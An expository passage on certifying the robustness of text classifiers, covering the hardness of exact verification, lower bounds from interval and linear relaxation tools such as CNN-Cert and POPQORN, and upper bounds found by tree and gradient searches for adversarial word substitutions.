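Another approach writes the whole network as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Soltanalian's experiments use a common encoding. Suppose z is the input of a ReLU, y is its output, and z ranges from −0.7 to 0.7, as s + t does when ε = 0.35. We add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, along with four constraints:

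y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ 0.7a,  y ≤ z + 0.7(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z, the active case. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, the inactive case. A general-purpose solver then searches over the values of a. (If we let a take any value between 0 and 1, we get a linear relaxation, which is much faster to solve but no longer exact.)

Branch and bound combines splitting with quick estimates. For ε = 0.25 in the two-ReLU example, neither ReLU can exceed 0.5, so the negative score is at most 1. This bound is too loose to show that the score stays below 0.6, so we split on the first ReLU. If it is inactive, only the second ReLU contributes, the score is at most 0.5, and this branch is finished. If it is active, the estimate is still 1, so we split on the second ReLU and find a maximum of 0.5 in both remaining cases. This makes three final cases instead of four.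 In a large network, one good estimate near the start can rule out an enormous number of cases, but in the worst case no branch can be finished until almost every ReLU has a fixed sign.

Katz and colleagues used the Reluplex solver on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved several safety properties, including robustness around certain inputs. Although these networks take only five input numbers, Weng and colleagues report that checking a single input could take a few hours. They considered Reluplex infeasible even for a small classifier of handwritten digits. Solvers have since improved, and Soltanalian notes steady progress in the annual verification competitions, along with large differences in difficulty between benchmarks.

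For comparison, the first layer of La Malfa and colleagues' convolutional network has 150 filters, each of which produces an output for every window of the text. If the windows are up to five words wide, that layer alone computes at least 3,150 outputs from the 1,250 input numbers of a 25-word review.

### Smooth gates

An LSTM can't be split into linear cases. It uses the sigmoid function in its gates and tanh elsewhere, which are smooth curves that rise from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 1. Neither curve has a straight segment, so no number of splits makes the network linear. The LSTM also multiplies its memory by its gates, which isn't linear because both factors depend on the words. The attention layers of transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain such products too. A solver can cut the curves into short intervals and enclose each piece between straight lines, but the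 encoding is then an approximation.

The theory is less settled for activation functions such as tanh than for ReLUs. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) explain in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that exact verification with such functions quickly falls outside the usual complexity classes. Whether any algorithm can decide these problems, however slowly, depends on contested mathematical hypotheses. The standard solution is to allow a tolerance δ. The algorithm must report a violation if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region, and safety if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. Bournez and colleagues prove that this version is NP-complete for feedforward networks with tanh or sigmoid functions, even if no layer has more than six units.

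A related problem is easier when the network is smooth. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) searched for the most harmful change to an input, penalizing its distance from the original instead of limiting it to a ball of fixed radius. If the network is smooth and the penalty is high enough, the objective has a single maximum, which gradient ascent can find. With ReLUs, finding the worst change is NP-hard. Even for smooth networks, the high penalty keeps the search close to the original input, so the method covers only small to moderate changes and doesn't compute the radius.

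### Estimates, few inputs and noisy weights

Estimating the clause network's radius to within some factor is no easier than computing it exactly. The radius is either just below ½ or infinite, so an estimate within a factor of 1,000 would still show whether the formula is satisfiable.

Weng and colleagues prove that even approximating the radius is hard in the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can return a lower bound and guarantee that the true radius is at most (1 − o(1)) ln n times that bound, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. The proof relies on the known difficulty of set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible. The theorem describes how the factor grows with n and sets no limit for a particular size, such as 10,000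 neurons, where ln n is about 9.2. It doesn't cover the L2 or L-infinity norm.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so an algorithm can compute the exact radius by visiting its linear regions one by one. If the network has one hidden layer of n neurons and only d inputs may change, there are at most about nᵈ regions. This is manageable when d is two or three, but even if the index set contains a single word, a 50-dimensional embedding makes d equal to 50.

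We would like an algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of n times a factor that depends only on d. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives strong evidence that none exists. It shows that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output is W[1]-hard in d. Such an algorithm would therefore yield a similar one for finding k mutually connected points in a graph, with k in place of d, which theorists consider very unlikely. Each further hidden layer moves the problem to a higher level of the W hierarchy of difficulty. If the number of layers may grow, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input. Limiting the width doesn't help either, since Bournez and colleagues prove NP-completeness for ReLU networks with four inputs and at most four neurons in each layer.

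The problem may be hard only for networks with finely tuned weights, and not for those with the irregular weights that training produces. Soltanalian tested this mathematically by adding independent random noise to every weight and constant. The clause network above is unsuitable for this test because one false clause changes the maximum by only ⅓, while the effects of the noise add up across the network. Soltanalian therefore used formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is also NP-hard, and their maximum outputs differ by at least m/30, which grows along with the noise's total effect.

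For weights between −1 and 1 and a noise level of about 0.0005, the probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), where m is the number of clauses in the formula. The formulas in the proof have at least 64 clauses, so this probability is below 0.04%. As a result, no sound and complete verifier can run efficiently on average on the noisy versions of every network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. Noise alone therefore does not make verification easy in general, though training could still produce networks that are easy to verify for some other reason.

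### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some published limits give a minimum running time rather than only ruling out an efficient algorithm. Many of them assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted ETH with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent as roughly n log log n / √(log n). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation by an internal Claude model.

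Two of the results above lost a part that depended on the hypothesis:

- Weng and colleagues had concluded that their L1 estimate takes nearly 2^(nᶜ) steps or more, for some fixed c between 0 and 1.
- Froese and colleagues had concluded that visiting all the linear regions is essentially the best possible method, because the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d.

The published arguments no longer support either conclusion, though neither is known to be false. The NP-hardness results still hold because they assume only that P and NP differ. The W[1]-hardness also holds. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that ETH implied the assumption behind it, but refuting ETH does not refute that assumption.

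Weaker hypotheses can restore much of what was lost. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose relying on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which they show is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, even if 0.99 is replaced by any other fixed exponent below 1. Soltanalian's network has only four ReLUs per clause, so under this hypothesis exact verification of N ReLUs also takes more than 2^(N^0.99) steps in the worst case. Weng and colleagues' conclusion should survive in a similar form, since it never specified c. Molter describes a hypothesis by Stefan Szeider about finding connected points in a grid-shaped graph. Froese and colleagues started from a running-time limit for a graph problem, and Szeider's hypothesis implies that limit, so it should restore their result too.

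The refutation doesn't speed up verifiers in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just runs an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Even in theory, a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't automatically speed up other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables.

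### Counting words instead

The word-only radius avoids these difficulties when few words may change, because every variant can be tested. Testing requires only the network's outputs, so it works equally well for ReLU networks, LSTMs and transformers.

With the vocabulary of 400,003 words, a 25-word text has 25 × 400,002 single swaps, or about 10 million. Two positions can be chosen in 300 ways, and each pair allows 400,002² double swaps, or about 48 trillion in total. At an assumed 100,000 runs per second, the single swaps take under two minutes and the double swaps about 15 years. Triple swaps would take about 47 million years.

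A limit on distance reduces the number of combinations to check. In the L-infinity norm, a text lies within ε of the original exactly when each of its words lies within ε of the word it replaces, so we only need to combine near neighbours. But if each word in a 25-word text has just ten neighbours within that distance, there are still 11²⁵ combinations, or about 10²⁶.

The word-only question is also NP-hard when the number of free positions can grow. The proof uses the clause network, with one text position for each variable and a vocabulary of three words whose embeddings are the numbers 0, ½ and 1. The starting text repeats the word at ½. Some substitution changes its label exactly when the formula is satisfiable, because the words at 0 and 1 can represent any assignment, and leaving a middle word in place never gives a higher output than rounding it to 0 or 1.

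## How is a lower bound on the radius proved?

We can prove that a ball is safe by finding a positive lower bound on the margin over the ball. Such a bound is quick to compute, even for networks that no exact solver can handle. It is usually lower than the true minimum of the margin, so some safe balls fail this test. The radius of the largest ball that passes is therefore a lower bound on the maximal safe radius.

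### The procedure

La Malfa and colleagues adapted two existing programs, which share their names with the papers that introduced them: *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) for convolutional networks and *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) for LSTMs. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a trial size ε for the ball.
2. Fix the word vectors at every position outside the index set, so that their coordinates become constants.
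3. Enclose the ball in a box, which gives each free coordinate a lowest and a highest value.
4. Go through the network layer by layer and find bounds that hold for every point in the box.
5. From the last bounds, compute a number that the margin cannot fall below. If it is positive, the ball is safe.
6. Try a larger ε after a pass and a smaller one after a failure, and stop when the two are close enough.

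The last step is the binary search from the previous section. Like other sound but incomplete verifiers, these programs never certify an unsafe ball, though they may fail to certify a safe one. The search therefore never returns a radius larger than the maximal safe radius.

The programs return the largest ε they find for which their own bounds prove that every text in the ball has the same label. La Malfa and colleagues describe this result as the largest ε for which every text in the ball has the same label, but that is literally the maximal safe radius itself.

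### Interval bounds

The simplest way to carry out step 4 is to give every number in the network a range. For a weighted sum, we set each input to whichever end of its range makes the sum largest, then to whichever end makes it smallest. For a ReLU, we replace any negative end of the input's range with zero.

In the two-ReLU example, the word at (0.5, 0.5) moves by (s, t), the positive score is always 0.6, and the negative score is ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(s − t). In the square of size ε, both s and t lie between −ε and ε. The sums s + t and s − t then lie between −2ε and 2ε, so each ReLU is between 0 and 2ε, and the negative score is at most 4ε. This is below 0.6 when ε is below 0.15, so interval bounds certify a radius of 0.15, half the exact radius of 0.3.

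The loss occurs when we add the two ReLUs. The first can reach 2ε only if t = ε, and the second only if t = −ε, so they never reach it together. The two ranges alone don't show that both sums depend on the same t.

### Two lines around a ReLU

Linear relaxation keeps that record by bounding each number in the network with linear functions of the input instead of two constants. Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need to be replaced by linear bounds.

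The method that Weng and colleagues call Fast-Lin starts from a range [l, u] for the input z of each ReLU. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always active and its output is z. If u is at most 0, the output is always 0. Neither case loses anything. If l is negative and u is positive, two parallel lines enclose the ReLU:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. To find the smallest possible margin, we use the upper line for a ReLU that reduces the margin and the lower line for one that increases it.

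In the example, both ReLUs reduce the margin, and both have l = −2ε and u = 2ε. The slope is ½ and the upper line is z/2 + ε, so the negative score is at most

(s + t)/2 + ε + (s − t)/2 + ε = s + 2ε

The t terms cancel, which cannot happen with interval bounds. The highest value in the square is 3ε, which is below 0.6 whenever ε is below 0.2.

| Method | Highest negative score it allows | Radius |
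|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 4ε | 0.15 |
| Linear relaxation | 3ε | 0.2 |
| Exact | 2ε | 0.3 |

The remaining loss comes from the lines themselves. At the displacement (ε, 0), both ReLUs have input ε and output ε, but the upper line gives 1.5ε for each. Splitting the ReLUs into their active and inactive cases would remove this error, but it has the drawback described in the previous section.

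For the L-infinity norm, enclosing the ball in a box loses no precision because the ball is already a box. For the L2 norm, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the edge of the ball, where n is the number of free coordinates, or about seven times as far for one 50-dimensional word. With linear bounds we don't need the box, because we can minimise a linear function over the L2 ball exactly, using the dual norm as we did for a linear classifier. In the example, working with the disc directly certifies an L2 radius of about 0.249, while enclosing it in a square first certifies only 0.2. The formulas in CNN-Cert and POPQORN can be applied to the L2 ball directly.

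### Several layers

We need the range of each ReLU's input before we can draw its lines, and in a network with more than one hidden layer, that range depends on all the earlier layers. Fast-Lin treats each unit as the output of a smaller network that ends at that unit. It bounds the first layer, uses those ranges to bound the second, and continues layer by layer until it has bounded the scores.

We compute each of these bounds by working backwards from the unit. We write the unit as a weighted sum of the ReLUs just before it and replace each ReLU with one of its lines, which gives a linear function of the inputs to those ReLUs. Those inputs are weighted sums of earlier ReLUs, so we repeat the substitution until we have a linear function of the input vector. The lowest value of this function over the ball is its value at the original text minus ε times the dual norm of its coefficients.

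Because the ranges l and u depend on ε, the final bound does not fall in a straight line as ε grows, and no simple formula gives the largest ε that passes. The procedure has to search for it instead. Even so, Weng and colleagues report certifying image classifiers with more than 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on one processor core.

The final check can also lose precision. Boopathy et al. and Ko et al. both describe comparing the lowest possible score of the predicted class with the highest possible score of a rival. Suppose the two scores are 1 + s and s, where s can vary between −ε and ε. The margin is always 1, but bounding the scores separately gives 1 − ε and ε, so the check fails once ε reaches 0.5. We can avoid this loss by treating the difference between the two scores as the network's output and bounding that.

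### How CNN-Cert handles convolutions

When we replace the ReLUs before a convolution with lines, the bound on each output is still a weighted sum over a window. Substituting in the previous layer widens this window. With filters of width three, a bound on a second-layer output involves five words, and one on a third-layer output involves seven.

CNN-Cert stores only the coefficients inside these windows. Earlier tools rewrote the convolution as a full table of weights, most of them zero, between every input and every output. In tests by Boopathy and colleagues on a four-layer classifier of handwritten digits, CNN-Cert took 2.3 seconds per image in the L-infinity norm, compared with 9.0 seconds for Fast-Lin and 853 seconds for a method based on linear programs.

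They also chose the lower line of each ReLU more carefully. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so the lower line doesn't have to be parallel to the upper one. Adapting the slope to each ReLU's range produced certified radii 14 to 25% larger than those from Fast-Lin on purely convolutional networks.

To apply this image program to text, La Malfa and colleagues treated the embedded text as a grid with one row per word. Their first-layer filters cover three neighbouring words and three neighbouring embedding coordinates. Fixing the words that are not being substituted makes the bound tighter and faster to compute. A 25-word review has 23 windows of three words, and at most three of them contain a given word. If only that word may change, the outputs of at least 20 windows are constant, and their ReLUs need no lines.

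Kim's standard design also keeps only the largest output of each filter, a step called max-pooling. CNN-Cert encloses this maximum between linear functions too, but the fit gets worse as the number of windows grows. Suppose that n outputs each range from 0 to 1. CNN-Cert's formula then gives the upper bound

(n − 1)/n + the mean of the n outputs

With 23 windows, this allows a maximum of 0.96 when every output is 0, and 1.96 when every output is 1.

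Boopathy and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. They compared an image classifier that used pooling with a version that had the same convolutions but no pooling. The average certified L-infinity radius was 0.0120 with pooling and 0.0273 without. But an attack, which searches for a nearby input that changes the label, had to search farther with pooling (0.1705) than without (0.1240). So the certified radius is probably smaller with pooling because the bounds are looser, not because the network is more fragile.

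### How POPQORN handles the gates of an LSTM

The products in an LSTM take two forms. The forget gate gives sigmoid(v) · z, and the input and output gates give sigmoid(v) · tanh(z). A line is not enough to bound a function of two variables, so Ko and colleagues use planes. For each product they look for coefficients such that

αv + βz + γ

lies above the product for all v and z in their ranges, and for a second set that lies below it.

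Suppose v and z both range from −1 to 1. The sigmoid of v then lies between 0.269 and 0.731, so the product sigmoid(v) · z differs from z/2 by at most 0.231. It therefore lies between the planes z/2 − 0.231 and z/2 + 0.231. Constant bounds would have to be −0.731 and 0.731, which are more than three times as far apart.

Ordinary products rarely have such a symmetric solution. For a lower plane, *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) counts six unknowns: three coefficients, the two coordinates of the point where the plane is closest to the surface, and a multiplier for the constraint. The best lines around a ReLU, a sigmoid or a tanh alone have explicit formulas, but Ko and colleagues search for each plane by gradient descent, which improves the coefficients in small steps. They then carry the bounds back from the last word to the first, as Fast-Lin does from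 the last layer to the first.

The proof is sound only if every plane stays on its own side of the surface over the whole rectangle of values. A numerical search does not guarantee this by itself, since it could stop with a plane that cuts slightly into the surface. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* fits planes to sampled points, so its planes could also cut into the surface between samples. *STR-Cert* (2024), which reuses those planes to certify programs that read text in images, describes how to look for the extreme points of the gap between plane and surface by setting the gap's partial derivatives to zero. Shifting the plane by the largest violation then makes it valid.

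POPQORN can allow changes to every word or to only one. Ko and colleagues used the single-word option to rank the words of a question by the smallest change that might alter the network's classification. POPQORN needs much more computation than CNN-Cert. On a server with 16 graphics processors, 1,000 inputs took about four hours for LSTMs with four steps and about a day for LSTMs with 14.

### Why the bounds loosen

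Each relaxed unit adds some slack, which widens the ranges we use to draw the next lines or planes, and wider ranges give a worse fit. In the sigmoid example, if v and z range from −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1, the planes have to be 0.762 from z/2 instead of 0.231, so doubling the ranges more than triples the slack.

This can compound quickly with depth. Consider a layer that replaces a number y with ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y), which equals y. If y lies between −ε and ε, the parallel lines give an upper bound of y + ε/2, which can reach 1.5ε. The lower bound is off by the same amount, so the next layer starts from a range 1.5 times too wide. After ten such layers, the range is about 58 times too wide, although the layers leave their input unchanged.

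With 0 as the lower line, the same calculation gives the exact range at every layer. Interval bounds are also exact here, so linear relaxation is not always tighter. The best line for one ReLU may not be the best for the final result. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* gives a similar example with a single LSTM cell, in which planes that minimised the local gap were much tighter than intervals but still failed to prove that the label was constant. The paper's method therefore chooses planes by their effect on the final bound.

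A lower bound can be compared with the exact radius only on very small networks. On a two-layer digit classifier with 20 units per layer, CNN-Cert certified an average L-infinity radius of 0.0371, while Reluplex computed an exact average of 0.0830. Weng and colleagues also found that the exact radius was two to three times the lower bound on small networks.

For larger networks, we can only compare the certified radius with the distance at which an attack has changed the label. The true radius lies between the two. Ko and colleagues made this comparison for LSTMs that read images of digits in 4, 7 or 14 steps. The table shows average L-infinity distances for networks with 32 hidden units.

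| Steps | Certified radius | Distance found by attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The certified radius halves as the number of steps grows, while the attack has to go slightly farther to change the label. The simplest explanation is that the bound gets looser with each step (each word, in a text), though a better attack might have found closer label changes in the longer networks.

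POPQORN's bounds were also loose in later tests, though the effect of length was less clear. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) compared it with their own program, DeepAgn, in *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*. DeepAgn estimates the maximal safe radius from the network's outputs alone. For an LSTM with four steps and 32 hidden units, POPQORN certified an average radius of 0.0081. DeepAgn's estimate was 0.3223, and an attack found label changes at 0.6211.

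In LSTMs with 64 hidden units, however, POPQORN's average certified radius rose from 0.0004 at four steps to 0.0309 at 56, and the ratio of DeepAgn's estimate to that radius fell from about 800 to 21. For a plain recurrent network, which has no gates, the two programs' results differed by a factor of only 1.4 at 14 steps, but POPQORN returned no valid number at 28 or 56. The slack therefore depends heavily on the network, and we cannot predict it from text length alone.

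### Lipschitz constants and grids

For images, Wu and colleagues instead use Lipschitz constants. If a class's score has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance d changes the score by at most L · d. The margin between two classes can then shrink by at most d times the sum of their constants. Dividing the margin at the original input by this sum gives a lower bound on the radius. With more than two classes, we compare the predicted class with each of the others and take the smallest result.

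The quality of the bound depends on the constant. In the two-ReLU example, the first layer can turn a displacement of size ε into two inputs of size 2ε, and the second layer adds them. Multiplying these effects gives a constant of 4 for the negative score, so the bound is 0.6/4 = 0.15, the same as with intervals. The true constant is 2, which would give the exact radius of 0.3. Such products give much weaker bounds in larger networks. On the four-layer digit classifier mentioned above, Boopathy and colleagues obtained an L-infinity radius of 0.0002 from such a product and 0.0491 from CNN-Cert.

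Testing a grid of points can make up for a poor constant. We run the network on regularly spaced points around the input and use the constant only to bound how much the margin can change between them. In the example, we test the 169 displacements in which s and t are multiples of 0.04 between −0.24 and 0.24, and the margin is at least 0.12 at all of them. Every point in the square of size 0.26 is within L-infinity distance 0.02 of a tested point, and even with the crude constant of 4, the margin changes by at most 0.08 over that distance. The whole square is therefore safe, and the lower bound rises from 0.15 to 0.26.

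Wu and colleagues prove how accurate such a grid can be. A cell's diameter, the distance between its opposite corners, is τ in the L-infinity norm and √n · τ in the L2 norm, where τ is the grid spacing and n is the number of free coordinates. Every point is within half a diameter of its nearest grid point, so they require the margin at every grid point to be large enough that the label cannot change within that distance.

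Let z be the nearest point to the original input that has a different label, and let r be its distance from that input. The grid point closest to z must also have a different label, since otherwise its margin would guarantee the original label at z. This grid point is at most r plus half a diameter from the original input. The distance to the nearest grid point with a different label is therefore between r and r plus half a diameter.

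The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. With three values per coordinate, a single 50-dimensional word has about 7 × 10²³ points. If all seven words of the "art" review may change, there are 350 coordinates and about 10¹⁶⁷ points. In the L2 norm, the spacing must also shrink as coordinates are added, because the diameter grows with √n. Keeping the error to 0.1 in 350 dimensions requires a spacing of about 0.01, or roughly 100 values per coordinate.

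Wu and colleagues explored the grid outwards from the input and raised the lower bound as they completed each level. Early rounds of this search took minutes, and later ones could take hours. For one image of a handwritten digit, with the L2 norm, they reached a lower bound of 0.012, while the nearest label change they had found was at a distance of 2.84.

The guarantee also fails if the constant is too small. DeepAgn estimates the constant by taking the steepest change among the points it has tested and multiplying it by a safety factor. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the constant at 0.1 as a test, the program reported an incorrect safe radius. DeepAgn's figures are therefore best read as estimates of the radius, whereas bounds from valid lines and planes don't require the assumption that a constant is large enough. DeepAgn's running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs that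 may change.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate of size ε covers every point in the ball, including points that are not word vectors, because the calculation does not use the vocabulary.

To apply a certificate to a particular substitution, we only need to measure the distance from the old word vector to the new one. The label stays the same if this distance is less than ε, but may or may not change if it is greater. In the two-ReLU example, linear relaxation cannot certify a word at L-infinity distance 0.25, even though substituting that word leaves the label unchanged. When only one word may change and ε exceeds the largest possible distance between two points in the embedding space, which is 1 in the L-infinity norm, the certificate covers every word in the vocabulary.

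A certificate also applies only to its own index set. Two certificates for single positions do not cover a change to both positions at once, because small changes at several positions can add up.

With several free words, the bound also depends on how the program measures the ball. In the L2 norm, POPQORN, by Ko and colleagues, lets each word move by up to ε separately, whereas La Malfa and colleagues' definition limits the combined distance to ε. POPQORN's region contains the smaller region set by that definition, so its certificate is still valid there, but it may understate the radius because it has to cover larger combined changes.

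## How is an upper bound found, and what lies between the two bounds?

A single text that the network labels differently from the original is enough to give an upper bound. If that text lies at distance D from the original, every ball of radius D or more contains it and is therefore unsafe, so the maximal safe radius is at most D. We can check this bound by running the network once on the new text and measuring the distance, whereas a lower bound needs a proof about every point in a ball. If we find several such texts, the nearest one gives the best upper bound.

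An absurd replacement gives an upper bound as valid as a perfect synonym does, because the radius depends only on labels and distances. The type of network doesn't matter either. La Malfa and colleagues used the same search to find upper bounds for both types of network, although they needed a different program for each to compute lower bounds.

The upper bound depends on which positions change. In the negative review "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre", La Malfa and colleagues replaced "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently", and their convolutional network labelled the result positive. This substitution gives an upper bound for any index set that contains both positions, but not for the position of "horrible" alone.

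### A tree of changed positions

Testing every variant soon becomes impractical when two or more words may change. La Malfa and colleagues therefore used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It tries random moves and spends more time on the branches that have worked well so far.

The root of the tree is the original text. Each vertex below it is a set of changed positions, with one position at the first level, two at the second, and so on. A vertex determines where the text changes but not which words go there. The program repeats four steps:

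1. Select the most promising vertex that has no children yet.
2. Add a child to it for each further position that could change.
3. For each child, try random replacements at its positions and record every text that gets a different label.
4. Update the scores of the vertices on the path back to the root.

La Malfa and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per child in step 3, so the first round on a 25-word review takes 25,000 runs of the network. They chose replacements from the words nearest to the original in L2 distance, up to a limit of 1,000 or 10,000. These limits are about 0.25% and 2.5% of the 400,003-word GloVe vocabulary.

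Random sampling can miss candidates. If the draws are independent and equally likely, 1,000 draws from 1,000 candidates miss any particular word about 37% of the time, and 1,000 draws from 10,000 candidates miss it about 90% of the time. La Malfa and colleagues also describe a version that favours near words. It picks a candidate at distance d with probability

(1 − d/S) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of candidates and S is the sum of their distances. With 1,000 candidates this changes very little. A word right next to the original is only about 0.2% more likely to come up than one at twice the average distance.

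With 1,000 candidates for each position, a 25-word text has 300 million variants with two changed words. La Malfa and colleagues tested only a random sample of such combinations.

### Choosing where to search next

In step 1, the program picks the vertex v with the highest value of

Q(v)/N(v) + α √(2 ln N(v′) / N(v))

Here Q(v) measures how far the replacements at v have lowered the network's confidence in the original label, N(v) is the number of visits to v, and v′ is the parent of v. The first term is larger for vertices where the confidence has dropped a lot, and the second is larger for vertices the program has rarely visited. The constant α, which La Malfa and colleagues set to 0.5, controls the balance between the two terms.

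Suppose a parent has two children and nine visits. The first child has eight visits and a first term of 0.30, and the second has one visit and a first term of 0.10. With α = 0.5, their totals are about 0.67 and 1.15, so the program explores the second child. With α = 0.1, the totals are about 0.37 and 0.31, so it returns to the first.

Q is usually the average drop over all simulations, but La Malfa and colleagues used the largest drop and report that it worked slightly better. An average can hide one harmful word among many harmless ones. If one replacement lowers the confidence by 0.6 and the other 999 lower it by 0.01 each, the average drop is only about 0.011. A position where every replacement lowers the confidence by 0.05 would rank higher by average, although none of its replacements does much damage.

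They also cite a known result that the probability of choosing a suboptimal branch tends to zero as the number of simulations grows without limit, and conclude that the search will find a label change if one exists. In practice, the search stops early and can only find label changes that use its candidate words. The score rewards a large drop in confidence rather than a short distance, so the texts the search finds may not be the nearest.

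The tree search that Wu and colleagues used for images scores each image directly by its distance from the original. Each move shifts one input coordinate by a fixed grid step. A random run continues until the network gives the chosen wrong label or the image leaves the search region. The program keeps the nearest adversarial image found so far, so its upper bound never rises. If it explores the whole tree, it finds the nearest adversarial image on the grid, and a finer grid can bring that image's distance closer to the true radius. A search over words can't use a finer grid, because the vocabulary fixes the available points.

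### The part-of-speech filter

Many nearby words would make the sentence ungrammatical, so La Malfa and colleagues filtered the replacements by part of speech. They used the Natural Language Toolkit, a public software library, to identify each word's part of speech from its context. The filter removes replacements with a different part of speech unless that part of speech still fits the sentence, as when an adjective replaces a noun. For example, it would not allow "the" to replace "strange".

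The filter checks grammar but doesn't check whether a substitution preserves meaning. In a technology news item that begins "dell exits lowend china consumer pc market", replacing "china" with "u.s." changed the label from "sci-tech" to "World". Both words are nouns and the topic is still technology, but the new sentence reports a different event. La Malfa and colleagues mention a stricter option that allows only synonyms and antonyms. Antonyms are a strange choice for a robustness test, since substituting one often should change the label.

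The filter makes the examples more plausible, but it can also loosen the upper bound, because removing candidates can raise the bound but never lower it.

### Upper bounds in the two-ReLU example

In the two-ReLU example, the original word is at (0.5, 0.5), and a displacement (s, t) gives a margin of

0.6 − ReLU(s + t) − ReLU(s − t)

Suppose the vocabulary now contains three other words.

| Displacement | L-infinity distance | Margin | Label |
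|---|---|---|---|
| (0.35, 0.1) | 0.35 | −0.1 | negative |
| (−0.4, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.6 | positive |
| (0.2, 0.45) | 0.45 | −0.05 | negative |

The word at distance 0.4 lies outside the maximal safe radius of 0.3, but it gives no upper bound because substituting it moves the input away from the decision boundary and doesn't change the classification. Each of the other two words gives an upper bound equal to its distance, and the smaller of these distances, 0.35, is the word-only radius.

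Suppose the original word is a noun and the word at distance 0.35 is a verb. The filter removes the verb, so the search finds only the word at distance 0.45. The upper bound is then 0.45, which is correct but looser than it could be.

### Three parts of the gap

Linear relaxation gave a lower bound of 0.2 in this example, so the gap between the bounds is 0.25. It has three parts.

| Part of the gap | From | To | Width |
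|---|---|---|---|
| Slack in the proof | 0.2 (lower bound) | 0.3 (maximal safe radius) | 0.1 |
| Space without suitable words | 0.3 (maximal safe radius) | 0.35 (word-only radius) | 0.05 |
| Incomplete search | 0.35 (word-only radius) | 0.45 (upper bound) | 0.1 |

More searching can remove only the part of the gap that comes from incomplete search. If we drop the filter and test all three words, the upper bound falls to the word-only radius of 0.35. This leaves a gap of 0.15 that further searching can't reduce. A better proof could raise the lower bound, but not above 0.3.

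The gap between the maximal safe radius and the word-only radius can be much wider in a real embedding. For any network, the word-only radius for a single position is at least the distance to the nearest other word. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002 in BERT-tiny, a small transformer whose vocabulary consists of words and pieces of words, called tokens. In the L-infinity norm, these perturbations are 3 to 7% of the smallest change that replaces one token with another, so that change is about 0.03. If a text in this embedding had a maximal safe radius of 0.002, even a complete search over tokens could not give an upper bound below about 0.03, which is 15 times as large.

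A complete search is possible when only one word changes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, tried every vocabulary word at each position and recorded the nearest one that changed the label. The distance to that word is the exact word-only radius for that position. They did not search pairs of positions because it would take too much computation. The table shows their L2 results for Yelp, using the smallest value over all positions in each review, averaged over ten reviews.

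| Transformer layers | Certified radius | Word-only radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.384 | 0.695 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.773 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.826 | 5% |

This gap must come from looseness in the proof and space without suitable words, not from incomplete search, but the experiment cannot separate the two contributions. From one layer to three, the word-only radius rises by about a fifth while the certified radius falls by a factor of nine. The most likely explanation is that the proof gets looser with each layer, but a shrinking maximal safe radius would produce the same pattern.

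### Searching between the words

To bring the upper bound below the word-only radius, we have to test points that are not words. A gradient search calculates how the margin changes with each free coordinate, then moves the coordinates a small step in the direction that lowers the margin. It repeats this until the label changes or it reaches its step limit. In the L-infinity norm, a common version moves every coordinate with a non-zero gradient by the same amount.

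The result can depend on the starting point, as three searches in the two-ReLU example show.

| Starting displacement | Path | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.02) | right, to just past (0.3, 0.02) | just over 0.3 |
| (0.02, 0.05) | diagonally, to just past (0.285, 0.315) | just over 0.315 |
| (−0.05, 0.02) | none, because both ReLUs are inactive and the gradient is zero | none |

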